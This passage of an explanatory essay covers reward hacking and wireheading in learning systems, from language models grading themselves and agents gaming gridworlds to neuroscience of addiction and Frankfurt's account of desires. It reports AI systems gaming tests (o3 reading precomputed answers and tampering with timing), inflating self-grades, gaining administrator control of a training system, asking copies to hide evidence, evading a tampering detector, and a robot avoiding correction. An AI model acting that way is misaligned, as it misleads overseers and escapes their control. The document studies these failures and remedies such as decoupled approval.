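The reward in the coding example, 1 for passing every test, has the same all-or-nothing form, and language models normally choose their words partly at random. But a hackable proxy may do little harm. With a credit of 0.49, the proxy in this example still misranks some policies, but the true rewards of a misranked pair differ by less than 0.1. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. It also counts good policies that earn little proxy reward and that training would probably never find. The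 theorem shows that a perfectly safe proxy is almost impossible, but experiments are needed to measure how much harm a real proxy does.

### Models that grade their own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests what happens when a model can simply write down its own reward. The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run had 500 rounds and came in one of three versions:

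- The model answered, and an outside check of its accuracy set the reward.
- The model answered and graded itself, but the outside check still set the reward.
- The model answered and graded itself, and its grade became the reward.

Both self-grading versions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from making the grade the reward. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their measured accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it had no effect. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of 0.20 under the outside check. The gap between grades and accuracy was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20.

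Part of the 0.55 gap may come from the outside check rather than overconfidence. The check counted the words each summary shared with a reference text, so a good summary in different words could get a low mark. But this affects both self-grading versions, so it doesn't explain why inflation was so much higher when the grade was the reward.

The paper also proves that cheating is the best policy under certain conditions. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.2 per round, while the model can always give itself a 1. Cheating then earns at least 0.8 more in any round, however heavily the model discounts the future. But training does not always lead a model to give up the task. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The paper suggests that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up. That seems unlikely, because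 accuracy earned nothing in this version. Mistral may have kept an ability that training did nothing to remove.

### Hidden scores in small worlds

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues created AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple grid games that includes Tomato Watering. Some of the games have both an *observed* reward, which the agent receives, and a *hidden* reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the games into text and gave them to four language models. The models received the grid and a list of possible moves, but no description of the goal. Each model played 100 rounds of up to 50 steps.

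In Absent Supervisor, the agent receives a penalty for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward penalizes the shortcut either way. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Game | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
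| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomato Watering | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In one Boat Race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over a single arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. GPT-5-mini also earned less observed reward on average than Qwen, so it may have failed to find a better plan rather than exploited the reward, even though its behaviour looks like classic reward hacking.

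Some of the apparent hacking was probably confusion about the task caused by missing instructions. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They stress that it still did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without the instruction, but the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

An agent can also earn a high hidden reward by accident. In a game that tests whether an agent lets people switch it off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

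The training experiments provide stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored poorly on both the observed and hidden rewards, with no comparable gap between the two. After training on Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-weight model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In Boat Race, the two largest models learned to go back and forth over an arrow, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0.

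Training went well in a game where the observed reward was also the true reward and the layout changed between training and testing. Island Navigation also has a single reward, but most of the models learned to walk into the water. They lost a point for every step and drowning ended the round, so they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but others did not.

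Çağatan and Zhao mainly blame a lack of exploration, saying the models settled on an obvious source of reward before they found the safe route. They tried giving credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves, and rewarding more varied output. None of these solved the problem, and a stronger reward for variety made the models' output incoherent.

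Poor exploration explains the failure in Island Navigation well, since reaching the goal earns far more reward than drowning. It explains the other two games less well. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more observed reward, so a model that tried both routes would still learn to take it. In Boat Race, going back and forth earned about 22 and Qwen's laps had earned about 24, so the reward favoured laps only slightly. Better exploration helps a learner find the behaviour its reward favours, but in these two games the reward hardly favoured the behaviour the designers wanted.

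### Frontier models and scoring code

METR found similar behaviour in 2025 in much more capable models. It gave them realistic programming and AI research tasks and looked for runs in which they exploited the scoring instead of solving the problem. One task was to write a fast program. o3 wrote one that looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and interfered with the timing.

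o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which makes it roughly 30% of runs there. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it every time. METR suspects that seeing the whole scoring function made cheating easier and gave o3 the idea, though the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. The true rates could be higher, because METR's methods for finding such runs each missed some cases.

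In at least one case, o3 could recognize that its exploit wasn't what the user wanted. After it produced its plan for the fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it consistently answered that its exploits were what the user wanted.

Clearer instructions made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3 planned to exploit the scoring. Rogero reprints the results:

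| Addition to the prompt | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help scientists fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the difference between 80% and 95% is only three runs, so there is little reason to think that asking for intended methods increased cheating. METR also expects that o3 could tell the Alzheimer's story was contrived. METR knows of only one case in which human testers, who earned more money for higher scores, exploited the scoring in this way. But they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

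Strictly speaking, these models were not getting any reward. METR's scores did not feed into training, and METR thinks the models had learned to cheat earlier, when it did earn them reward. Kim's mice likewise kept poking after the light had stopped, but they could still learn from its absence. o3's weights stayed fixed during the tests, so its failed attempts could not make later ones less likely. (Whether such a model wants reward is a separate question.)

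### Rates in 2026

By June 2026, models were cheating often enough to disrupt measurements of their abilities. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR was estimating how long a task the model could complete in 50% of attempts, with length measured by the time people need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

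Anthropic has tested its models on programming problems that can't be solved honestly, so any apparent success must involve cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's hacking rate as 37.5%, or 20% with a prompt against hacking. The prompt lowered the older Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 45% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the prompt reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24% to 31.6%. Instructions therefore reduced hacking more in Mythos Preview than in o3.

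Other 2026 figures vary widely. Rogero cites a METR finding that Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of one set of tasks. The software company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, and judged that 63% of the successes had retrieved a known solution. Rates look much lower in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company. This is a narrower kind of misbehaviour, and most everyday requests give the model no reason to attempt it, so the same model could have a rate of 37.5% on impossible problems and below 0.01% in daily work.

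Evidence is mixed on whether reward hacking increases with model capability. Cursor found it "far more common" in newer models, though less so for GPT models. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, on which more capable models did it less. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking during training becomes harder as models advance, and that the company was fixing or removing training tasks that encouraged it.

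A fall in the rate of detected cheating would also be hard to interpret. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward it for cheating in ways the monitor misses. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and would worry more about a later model that showed much less of it. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, models had tried to get another copy of themselves to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

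### What each learner can reach

A rat can choose what to eat, but it can't implant an electrode or connect a lever to one. Olds and Milner's rats could control when the current came only because people had built the equipment, and they could not change the current's strength or where it went.

People have much more access to their own reward systems. They can find drugs, learn what they do and take them to change how they feel, or have a surgeon implant an electrode. They can also limit their exposure to rewards, for example by keeping sweets out of the house. But nobody can set their own dopamine response just by deciding to, and other people control most of the equipment for changing it directly.

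A deployed language model usually has fixed weights and receives no reward, so faking a test result may mislead the user but doesn't benefit the model. Its answers can still indirectly affect later training if developers collect users' ratings or reuse the answers, as happened with the goblins.

During training, a model's answers determine its reward, so it can always try to feed the reward process false input. Whether it can alter the process depends on what the developers have left accessible. A model that only writes text can't edit the program that scores it, but a coding agent may be able to if it runs on the same computer as that program. Rogero describes a case at OpenAI in which models exploited an internal software system for more than two months and eventually gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only after a crash in early July 2026. It closed the gaps and continued training,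 but within days the models had found another way to use the system to communicate. Such access may not include the code that calculates reward, but it goes far beyond what the developers intended.

A model that can fake its test results has less control over its learning signal than an experimenter who controls dopamine neurons with light. Under GRPO, a cheating answer gets a large advantage when few others in its group cheat, but no advantage once every answer passes by cheating. The model keeps cheating because nothing scores better, but training no longer strengthens the behavior. The light in Usypchuk's experiment seemed to avoid this loss of signal by acting after the brain had subtracted its prediction. A model could do the same only if it could also change the code that subtracts the group's mean score.

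## Why a learning rule alone cannot sort reward sources

A correct program and a faked test result can both earn a coding model a reward of 1. If everything else that reaches the learning rule is also the same, the rule changes the weights in the same way. The usual learning rules have the form

new weights = f(old weights, state, action, reward, next state)

where f is a fixed calculation such as the TD update. Take two copies of a learner with the same starting weights, and give them the same sequence of states, actions, rewards and next states. Their weights match after the first update, so they also match after the second and after every later one. (If the rule involves chance, each copy has the same probability of reaching any given set of weights.) Food may have caused the rewards in one sequence and an electrode in the other, but nothing in either copy's weights can record that.

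### Two levers

Suppose a programmer builds a simulated rat to look for food. It can press a lever that delivers food or a lever that works an electrode, which sets the reward directly. The programmer endorses the food as a source of reward but not the electrode. The learner keeps a value for each lever, which settles at that lever's reward, and it chooses by a common formula:

probability of pressing the right lever = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × (right value − left value)))

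| Left lever | Right lever | Share of presses on the right lever |
|---|---|---|
| Food, r = 1 | Electrode, r = 1 | 50% |
| Food, r = 1 | Electrode, r = 1.2 | 73% |
| Food, r = 1 | More food, r = 1.2 | 73% |

When the rewards are equal, the learner has no preference. When the electrode's reward is 1.2, the learner prefers the electrode exactly as much as it would prefer a slightly larger meal. The programmer wants it to choose the right lever in the last row and the left lever in the row above, but both rows have the same rewards.

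The electrode might add to the prediction error rather than to the reward, as the light seemed to do in Usypchuk's rats. The two levers would then produce different learning, but the extra error would raise the value of the electrode's lever, so the learner would press it even more.

### When the learner can see the source

A real rat could easily tell the levers apart, because food has a taste and an electric current does not. If the state includes taste, the sequences differ, and the learner can store different predictions for the two levers. (The responses of dopamine neurons to a change of flavour suggest that brains register differences of this kind.)

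Even a learner that can tell the sources apart still ranks them by r. To make it avoid the electrode, the programmer could subtract 0.5 from the reward whenever current flows. The electrode would then be worth 0.7, and the learner would press the food lever 82% of the time. This change in behavior would come from the standard the programmer put into the reward function, since the learning rule would be the same.

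A second programmer, who studies brain stimulation, might endorse the electrode and subtract 0.5 from the reward for food instead. Until one of them makes a subtraction, the learner's experience is the same under either programmer, so no analysis of that experience could show which lever its programmer endorses.

Some reward functions can't represent the difference between reward sources. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies rewards that depend only on the outcome, not on how it came about. A designer who objects to how an outcome was reached, rather than to the outcome itself, would have to include the way it was reached in the description of the outcome.

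A more capable learner might try to work out what its reward is supposed to mean, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the ambiguity would remain. Suppose people send an agent a large reward to show that they like something about the world. The agent may conclude that they like the state of the world, or that they like sending the reward. Both ideas fit every reward it has received, and Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the second. An agent that believes the second has a reason to take control of its reward.

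### Looking for a pattern in time

Rewards that a person rejects might still follow a recognisable pattern over time. Redish proposed that drugs cause a prediction error that never fades, which would be easy to detect, but the experiments with cocaine did not support this. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024) argues instead that addictions work through the same reward process as other choices and differ only in their time course. In his view, people prefer an addictive reward temporarily, whereas a real goal survives such temporary preferences.

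One possible cause is a burst of rewarding power, for instance when a drug or strong emotion arouses an appetite that the person had not allowed for. Another is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value falls steeply over a short delay and more gently over a long one:

value now = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Suppose k is 0.25 per hour, a drink at 10 pm is worth 4, and feeling rested at 7 am is worth 10. At noon, the drink is worth 1.14 and feeling rested is worth 1.74, so the person plans to skip the drink. The preference flips at 8 pm, and by 10 pm the drink is worth 4 and feeling rested is worth 3.08. With a single discount factor γ, the preference would never flip, because the ratio between the two values would stay the same all day.

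A learning rule with a memory could record which option the learner preferred in advance and which they preferred when the time came, then lower the reward for any option preferred only when the time came. This would lower the reward for the late drink. It would not penalize slow rewards such as those from study or exercise, since people often plan to do these things and lose the will only when the time comes. But the memory would have to be long enough. A rule with a one-month memory would miss most of the harm from smoking, and would register the effort of learning the violin but little of the benefit.

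Volatile rewards can make a preference for the better activity short-lived. Suppose research gives a reward of 10 on one day in ten and nothing on the others, while a routine job gives 0.8 every day. Research gives more on average, at 1 a day. With a learning rate of 0.2, a success might raise the learned value of research from 0.5 to 2.4, but five empty days would bring it down to 0.79, just below the job. A rule that penalised every short-lived preference would therefore penalise research. It could avoid this by comparing near and far preferences that the learner formed from the same evidence, but it would need many more observations.

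Even a careful version of the rule fails when the preference is stable. A learner that gets 1.2 from the electrode and 1 from food prefers the electrode from any distance, so its preference never reverses. Ainslie accepts this limit. If an addictive preference were stable, only its eventual harm to evolutionary fitness would distinguish it from a normal goal, and fitness is a poor guide to what people want.

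A flip also shows only that two preferences conflict. Ainslie favors the one that lasts, which is usually sensible. But a man who plans for weeks to ignore his brother at a wedding, and then embraces him at the door, may be glad he acted on the brief preference. A learner can use the record of flips to apply Ainslie's standard, but not to derive it.

### Theorems about corrupted reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues model the problem mathematically. A *corruption function*, which can differ from state to state, converts the true reward into the observed one. A learner's *regret* is how much less true reward it collects than one that had the correct information from the start.

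Their main negative theorem assumes that any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with an opposite one that looks the same. For the two levers, such a pair could be:

| | True reward of food | True reward of electrode | Observed reward of either |
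|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| World B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A learner observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Over 100 presses, its true rewards in the two worlds must add up to 100. If it always presses the food lever, it gets 100 in world A and nothing in world B. The safest plan is to divide its presses equally, which gives a regret of 50 in either world, half the worst possible.

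Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. They therefore also studied an easier problem, in which the learner can move freely, many states have high true reward and only a few states can be corrupt. With ten states, two of which may be corrupt, an ordinary learner can still have an average regret of 0.9 per step, where the maximum is 1. A learner that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it settles on the state that looks best on the evidence, and in some possible world that state is corrupt. This is a worst case, so the same learner could do well in most worlds.

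A designer can reduce the danger without sorting the sources. A *quantilising* agent chooses at random among all the states with high observed reward, rather than going to the highest. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt and the other assumptions of the easier problem hold, its average regret is at most about 0.06. Choosing at random makes the agent unlikely to land on the electrode when there are hundreds of good alternatives, but it would help little in a box with two levers.

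### Inferring the standard from behaviour

Perhaps a learner could find the missing standard by watching the person who holds it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. They split a person into a reward function, which expresses what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour, complete with any biases:

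policy = planner(reward function)

An observer sees only the policy. If a woman smokes at every break, at least three explanations fit:

- She wants cigarettes and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid cigarettes and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing, and lights up by reflex.

All three predict that she would smoke the same cigarettes, including in situations nobody has observed yet. More observation of her behavior therefore doesn't help distinguish them, even if the observer eventually knows what she would do in every possible situation.

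Scientists normally choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both the wants and the planner, as in the second explanation, makes the program only slightly longer. The reflex explanation is probably shorter than a realistic one, which would have to describe many biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and a realistic explanation would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

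The claim that realistic explanations are longer rests on informal arguments rather than proof. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, because somebody could invent one that describes the realistic explanation with a single symbol, though they would need to know that explanation already.

In practice, people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People can't get these assumptions from observation alone. For example, most of us would take a smoker's statement that she wants to quit as better evidence of her wishes than the fact that she keeps smoking. The statement and the smoking are both behaviour, and giving one more weight is a normative assumption.

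### Brain recordings and the smoker's welfare

Economists meet this problem when they ask whether a policy makes smokers better off. In the theory of *rational addiction*, smokers consider future consequences and choose consistently. In another theory, cues such as the sight of a lighter trigger choices against their long-run interests. Both theories can predict the same purchases and stated wish to stop.

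Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, proves that brain recordings can distinguish between two such theories if the theories imply different prediction errors or values for the same choices. The proof assumes that researchers test both theories in the same environment and decide in advance what kinds of relationship they will allow between the recordings and those quantities. Zhu notes that existing studies of adolescent smokers don't meet these conditions.

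No recording can decide what should count as welfare, however. Zhu uses a model in which a smoker acts on, and learns from, a mixture of long-run and short-run interests:

reward = λ × long-run value + (1 − λ) × short-run value

Suppose a cigarette has a long-run value of −2 and a short-run value of +3. Normally the weight on long-run value, λ, is 0.8, so the reward for smoking is −1 and the person doesn't smoke. Seeing a lighter lowers λ to 0.3, which raises the reward to +1.5, and the person smokes. A policy of hiding lighters would gain 2 for each cigarette avoided if the government judged it by long-run value, but lose 3 if it used short-run value. Every choice and recording fits both standards, because the standard is used only to score the policy.

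Zhu's main example is the United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which bans tobacco sales based on the buyer's date of birth. The government's assessment valued a year of life in good health at £70,000 and used no brain measurements. Brain recordings might have helped show how teenagers start smoking, but the government would still have needed an argument for judging the ban by its effects on health.

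Zhu extends the argument to artificial agents trained on human feedback. Developers can read the reward r directly, so measuring it is no longer a problem, but they still have to argue that a high r is good for the user.

### Feedback from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If being in a state inflates the observed reward, the learner gets no evidence of the error. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, in which the learner can find out about one state while it is in another. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. With decoupled feedback, the robot could go to the kitchen and ask a person how good standing in the shower is.

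Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the feedback that a learner receives there. An ordinary learner, which gets feedback only on the state it is in, observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the learner instead gets a report on both states while in each one, and both reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, the reports must be right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

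A learner can discover a state's true reward if it gets a report on that state from a place known to be safe. Without a safe place, it needs reports from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. If two could be corrupt, five are enough, because at least three of the five reports will be accurate, which is a majority.

The guarantee holds only if errors come from the place where the learner receives the report. If the person in the kitchen is wrong about showers, and would be equally wrong in the garden, the reports will agree and still mislead the robot. Somebody must also set a limit on how many places could be corrupt. The accurate reports must come from a source that already has the right standard, such as a person who knows what the robot is for.

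*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method based on this idea. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently, carries out one, and learns only from a supervisor's rating of the other. Suppose the supervisor rates gathering apples 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating reaches the agent. If the agent learned from ratings of the action it carried out, apples would score 1 and tampering 10. If the rated action is instead chosen separately and the agent tampers half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to both ratings. Apples then score 6 and tampering 5, so the supervisor's ranking is preserved.

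The researchers tested this in a simulated room where agents collected apples. The feedback depended on the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push. Four of the agents used closely related learning methods:

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
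| Approval of the action it carried out | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 12% | 11.9 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval, which the agents pursued without planning beyond the current step. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by about half. The detector worked well on the kind of agent it was trained on, but an agent trained against it eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time and often escaped detection.

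The method assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. If an agent could persuade the supervisor to like tampering in particular, the effect would no longer cancel out. The method also assumes that the supervisor knows which action is best in the long run. In the experiment, Uesato and colleagues used a network trained on the true rewards as the supervisor, so the agents had a correct standard from the beginning.

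### A causal model of the reward

A learner could also use a model of how its reward comes about. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use diagrams with arrows from actions to their effects and from those effects to reward. In their main example, a robot moves objects to a goal area and receives

reward = d × diamonds + k × rocks

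The designer wants d to be 1 and k to be −1, but the settings start reversed, so the robot earns reward for rocks. The user corrects the settings if the robot visits. The robot can also flip each setting itself by standing on a switch. An ordinary agent sets both to 1 and collects everything.

A standard description of the task treats the settings as part of the state, so it doesn't identify flipping them as tampering. The diagram separates two routes from the robot's actions to its reward, one through the objects it moves and one through the settings. A similar diagram could separate food's route to reward from the electrode's. But both routes lead to reward, so the designer still has to specify which one is intended and draw the arrows correctly.

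Everitt and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to use such a model to learn what the designer intends. In the first, the agent treats the user's corrections as evidence about a hidden, intended reward function. The designer must then specify how people's wishes lead to corrections, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. In the second, the agent works out what its reward function would have become if it had followed a harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The designer must then choose a policy that really is harmless, and the agent must predict the policy's results accurately.

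### Judging the future by the present reward function

Another remedy changes how an agent evaluates its plans. An ordinary planner scores each future state with the reward function in force at that time, but an agent could instead score all future states with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose this, in 2007, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

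Suppose the robot's settings already reward diamonds and penalise rocks, and it considers flipping a switch so that it will earn reward for rocks too. The robot judges this plan by its present settings, under which each future rock is still worth −1, so the plan has no appeal. The mother who judged the experience machine by her present values planned the same way.

This creates a new problem when the present settings are wrong. A robot that expects new settings to change its later behaviour has a reason to protect the old ones. In the game, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe a second version, which plans as if it would always follow its present settings. This version has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so the user corrects its settings and it gathers diamonds.

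Both versions assume that the settings affect the world only through what the agent does. If other agents could read the settings, an agent might change them to prove that it would cooperate. The method also needs an agent that plans. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, mention that some remedies need access to the agent's explicit model of its environment. Language models trained with GRPO don't necessarily have such a model that developers can find.

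Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed a related design for an agent that is unsure what to value and has many possible utility functions, whose probabilities change as it learns. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent judges each possible future by the utility functions that would be probable if that future happened. The example is a drone that can take a sandwich to your home or your workplace. If the drone counted its own arrival at your workplace as evidence that you wanted the sandwich there, it would conclude that whichever destination it chose was right. To prevent this, a designer can require that the agent's actions not change, on average, what it concludes about your wishes.

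An agent's current reward function is only as good as whatever shaped it. A person who already values heroin above everything else would judge a life without it by that standard, and might refuse treatment. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs can remove an agent's reason to tamper with its reward without settling how to specify a good reward function.

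## How people and models come to disown what was rewarded

Some people who use heroin would choose it over anything else, while others hate the habit and still can't stop. A learning rule that receives only the reward can't distinguish these cases, so the people who hate their habit must be judging it by some further standard.

### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such a standard in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Wanting a cigarette is a *first-order* desire, and wanting to be free of that craving is a *second-order* desire. Frankfurt was most interested in the *second-order volition*, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Some second-order desires are not volitions. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, without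 wanting to act on it.

Frankfurt then imagined three addicts with the same physical craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and wants to act on the second desire. The willing addict is glad of the craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a *wanton*, may feel both desires but doesn't care which one leads to action. Frankfurt thought animals and very young children are wantons too.

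All of these addicts could take the same dose and get the same reward from it. A learner that stores one value for each action, like the simulated rat with two levers, can at best be a wanton. Its two values may be almost equal, but it cannot represent which one should determine its action.

In 1975, the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order volition is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as the person's own view when the craving does not. If it needs a third-order desire to support it, that desire needs a fourth, and the series never ends. Frankfurt had answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire. Watson replied that a person could then commit to a first-order desire, which would make the higher levels unnecessary. He instead distinguished what people desire from what they value, meaning what they judge worth having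 or doing.

On either account, a person can disown a desire that reward has strengthened, even if reward also influenced the judgement against it. For example, a smoker may want to quit partly because friends praised every earlier attempt, and the wish to quit can still be the smoker's considered view.

### Wanting without liking

People can keep pursuing something they reject. Robinson and Berridge, the psychologists who gave up the idea that dopamine is pleasure, explain part of this by separating "liking" from "wanting". Liking is the pleasure of the moment. Wanting, which they also call *incentive salience*, is the pull of a reward or its cues, and is more like a craving than a plan.

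Researchers measure liking in animals by how the animals react to tastes. Rats, monkeys and newborn babies lick their lips at something sweet and gape at something bitter. In work Berridge and Robinson published in 1998, rats that had lost up to 99% of the dopamine in their striatum no longer fed themselves and would have starved without help. When sugar water reached their mouths, they still licked their lips as much as other rats did.

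Extra dopamine increases wanting without changing liking. Susana Peciña and colleagues reported in 2003 that mutant mice with unusually high dopamine ran to a sweet reward more directly than normal mice, but did not react to the taste with more pleasure. In a 2020 study, Shelley Warlow, Berridge and colleagues used light to stimulate neurons in the central amygdala whenever rats approached or touched a metal rod that gave them a shock. The rats kept going back to touch the rod, though it is hard to see what they could have liked about it.

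These experiments can't show what the animals felt, because lip-licking is not a report of pleasure. But they make it plausible that the brain can produce a strong pull towards something without matching enjoyment. Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more responsive, so an addict may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before.

Endorsing something is different from wanting or liking it. Someone who has just taken up running may endorse it without yet wanting or liking it. The split between wanting and liking explains how an unwelcome craving can persist, but the person judges it unwelcome by a standard other than wanting or liking.

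### Compulsions from Parkinson's drugs

Doctors often treat Parkinson's disease with *dopamine agonists*, drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Neuropsychiatric Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* describes these impulse control disorders as repetitive and excessive behaviour that interferes with major areas of life. Related problems include *punding*, in which patients keep repeating a purposeless activity.

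Three studies compare patients who took agonists with patients who did not. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues examined 3,090 patients for the DOMINION study of 2010. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, examined 470 patients in Luxembourg. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 306 French patients who had no impulse control disorder at the start, and estimated how many would develop one within five years.

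| Study | What it measured | Took an agonist | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINION | Disorder at the time of the study | 17.1% | 6.9% |
| Binck and colleagues | Disorder at the time of the study | 15.4% | 6.9% |
| Corvol and colleagues | New disorder within five years | 51.5% | 12.4% |

For all of Corvol's patients, the five-year figure was 46.1%. It is much higher than the others because it counts everyone who develops a disorder at some point, including those who later recover. In the ICARUS study, between 26.5% and 29.3% of patients had a disorder at any one time, according to *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease*. The figures also depend heavily on the definition. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of patients reported at least one impulsive behaviour, 23.2% reported binge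 eating, and only 4.2% reported pathological gambling.

There is a strong case that agonists are a cause of these disorders, although nobody assigned these patients to their drugs at random, and those on agonists may have differed from the rest in other ways. Corvol's group found that the risk rose with the dose and the length of treatment, and that the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. Similar compulsions appear in people without Parkinson's disease who take the same drugs for restless legs.

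Stopping dopamine agonists can be hard. In 2010, Christina Rabinak and Melissa Nirenberg described 26 patients who had reduced their dose. Five of them, all of whom had had compulsions, developed anxiety, panic attacks, low mood or cravings for the drug, and other dopamine medication did not relieve them.

One explanation is that an agonist keeps acting on dopamine receptors while dopamine neurons pause, so the patient learns less from a disappointment than they should. Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2004 that Parkinson's patients learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones when on medication, and more from bad outcomes when off it.

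A slot machine shows how this could produce gambling. Suppose each play costs 1 and one play in ten pays out 9, so the player gains 8 on a win, loses 1 otherwise, and loses 0.1 per play on average. A learner that treats good and bad surprises equally gives the machine a value of −0.1 and leaves it alone. If a drug halves learning from bad surprises, the value settles where

0.1 × (8 − V) = 0.9 × 0.5 × (V + 1)

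which gives a V of about +0.64. The losses are the same, but the machine now looks well worth playing.

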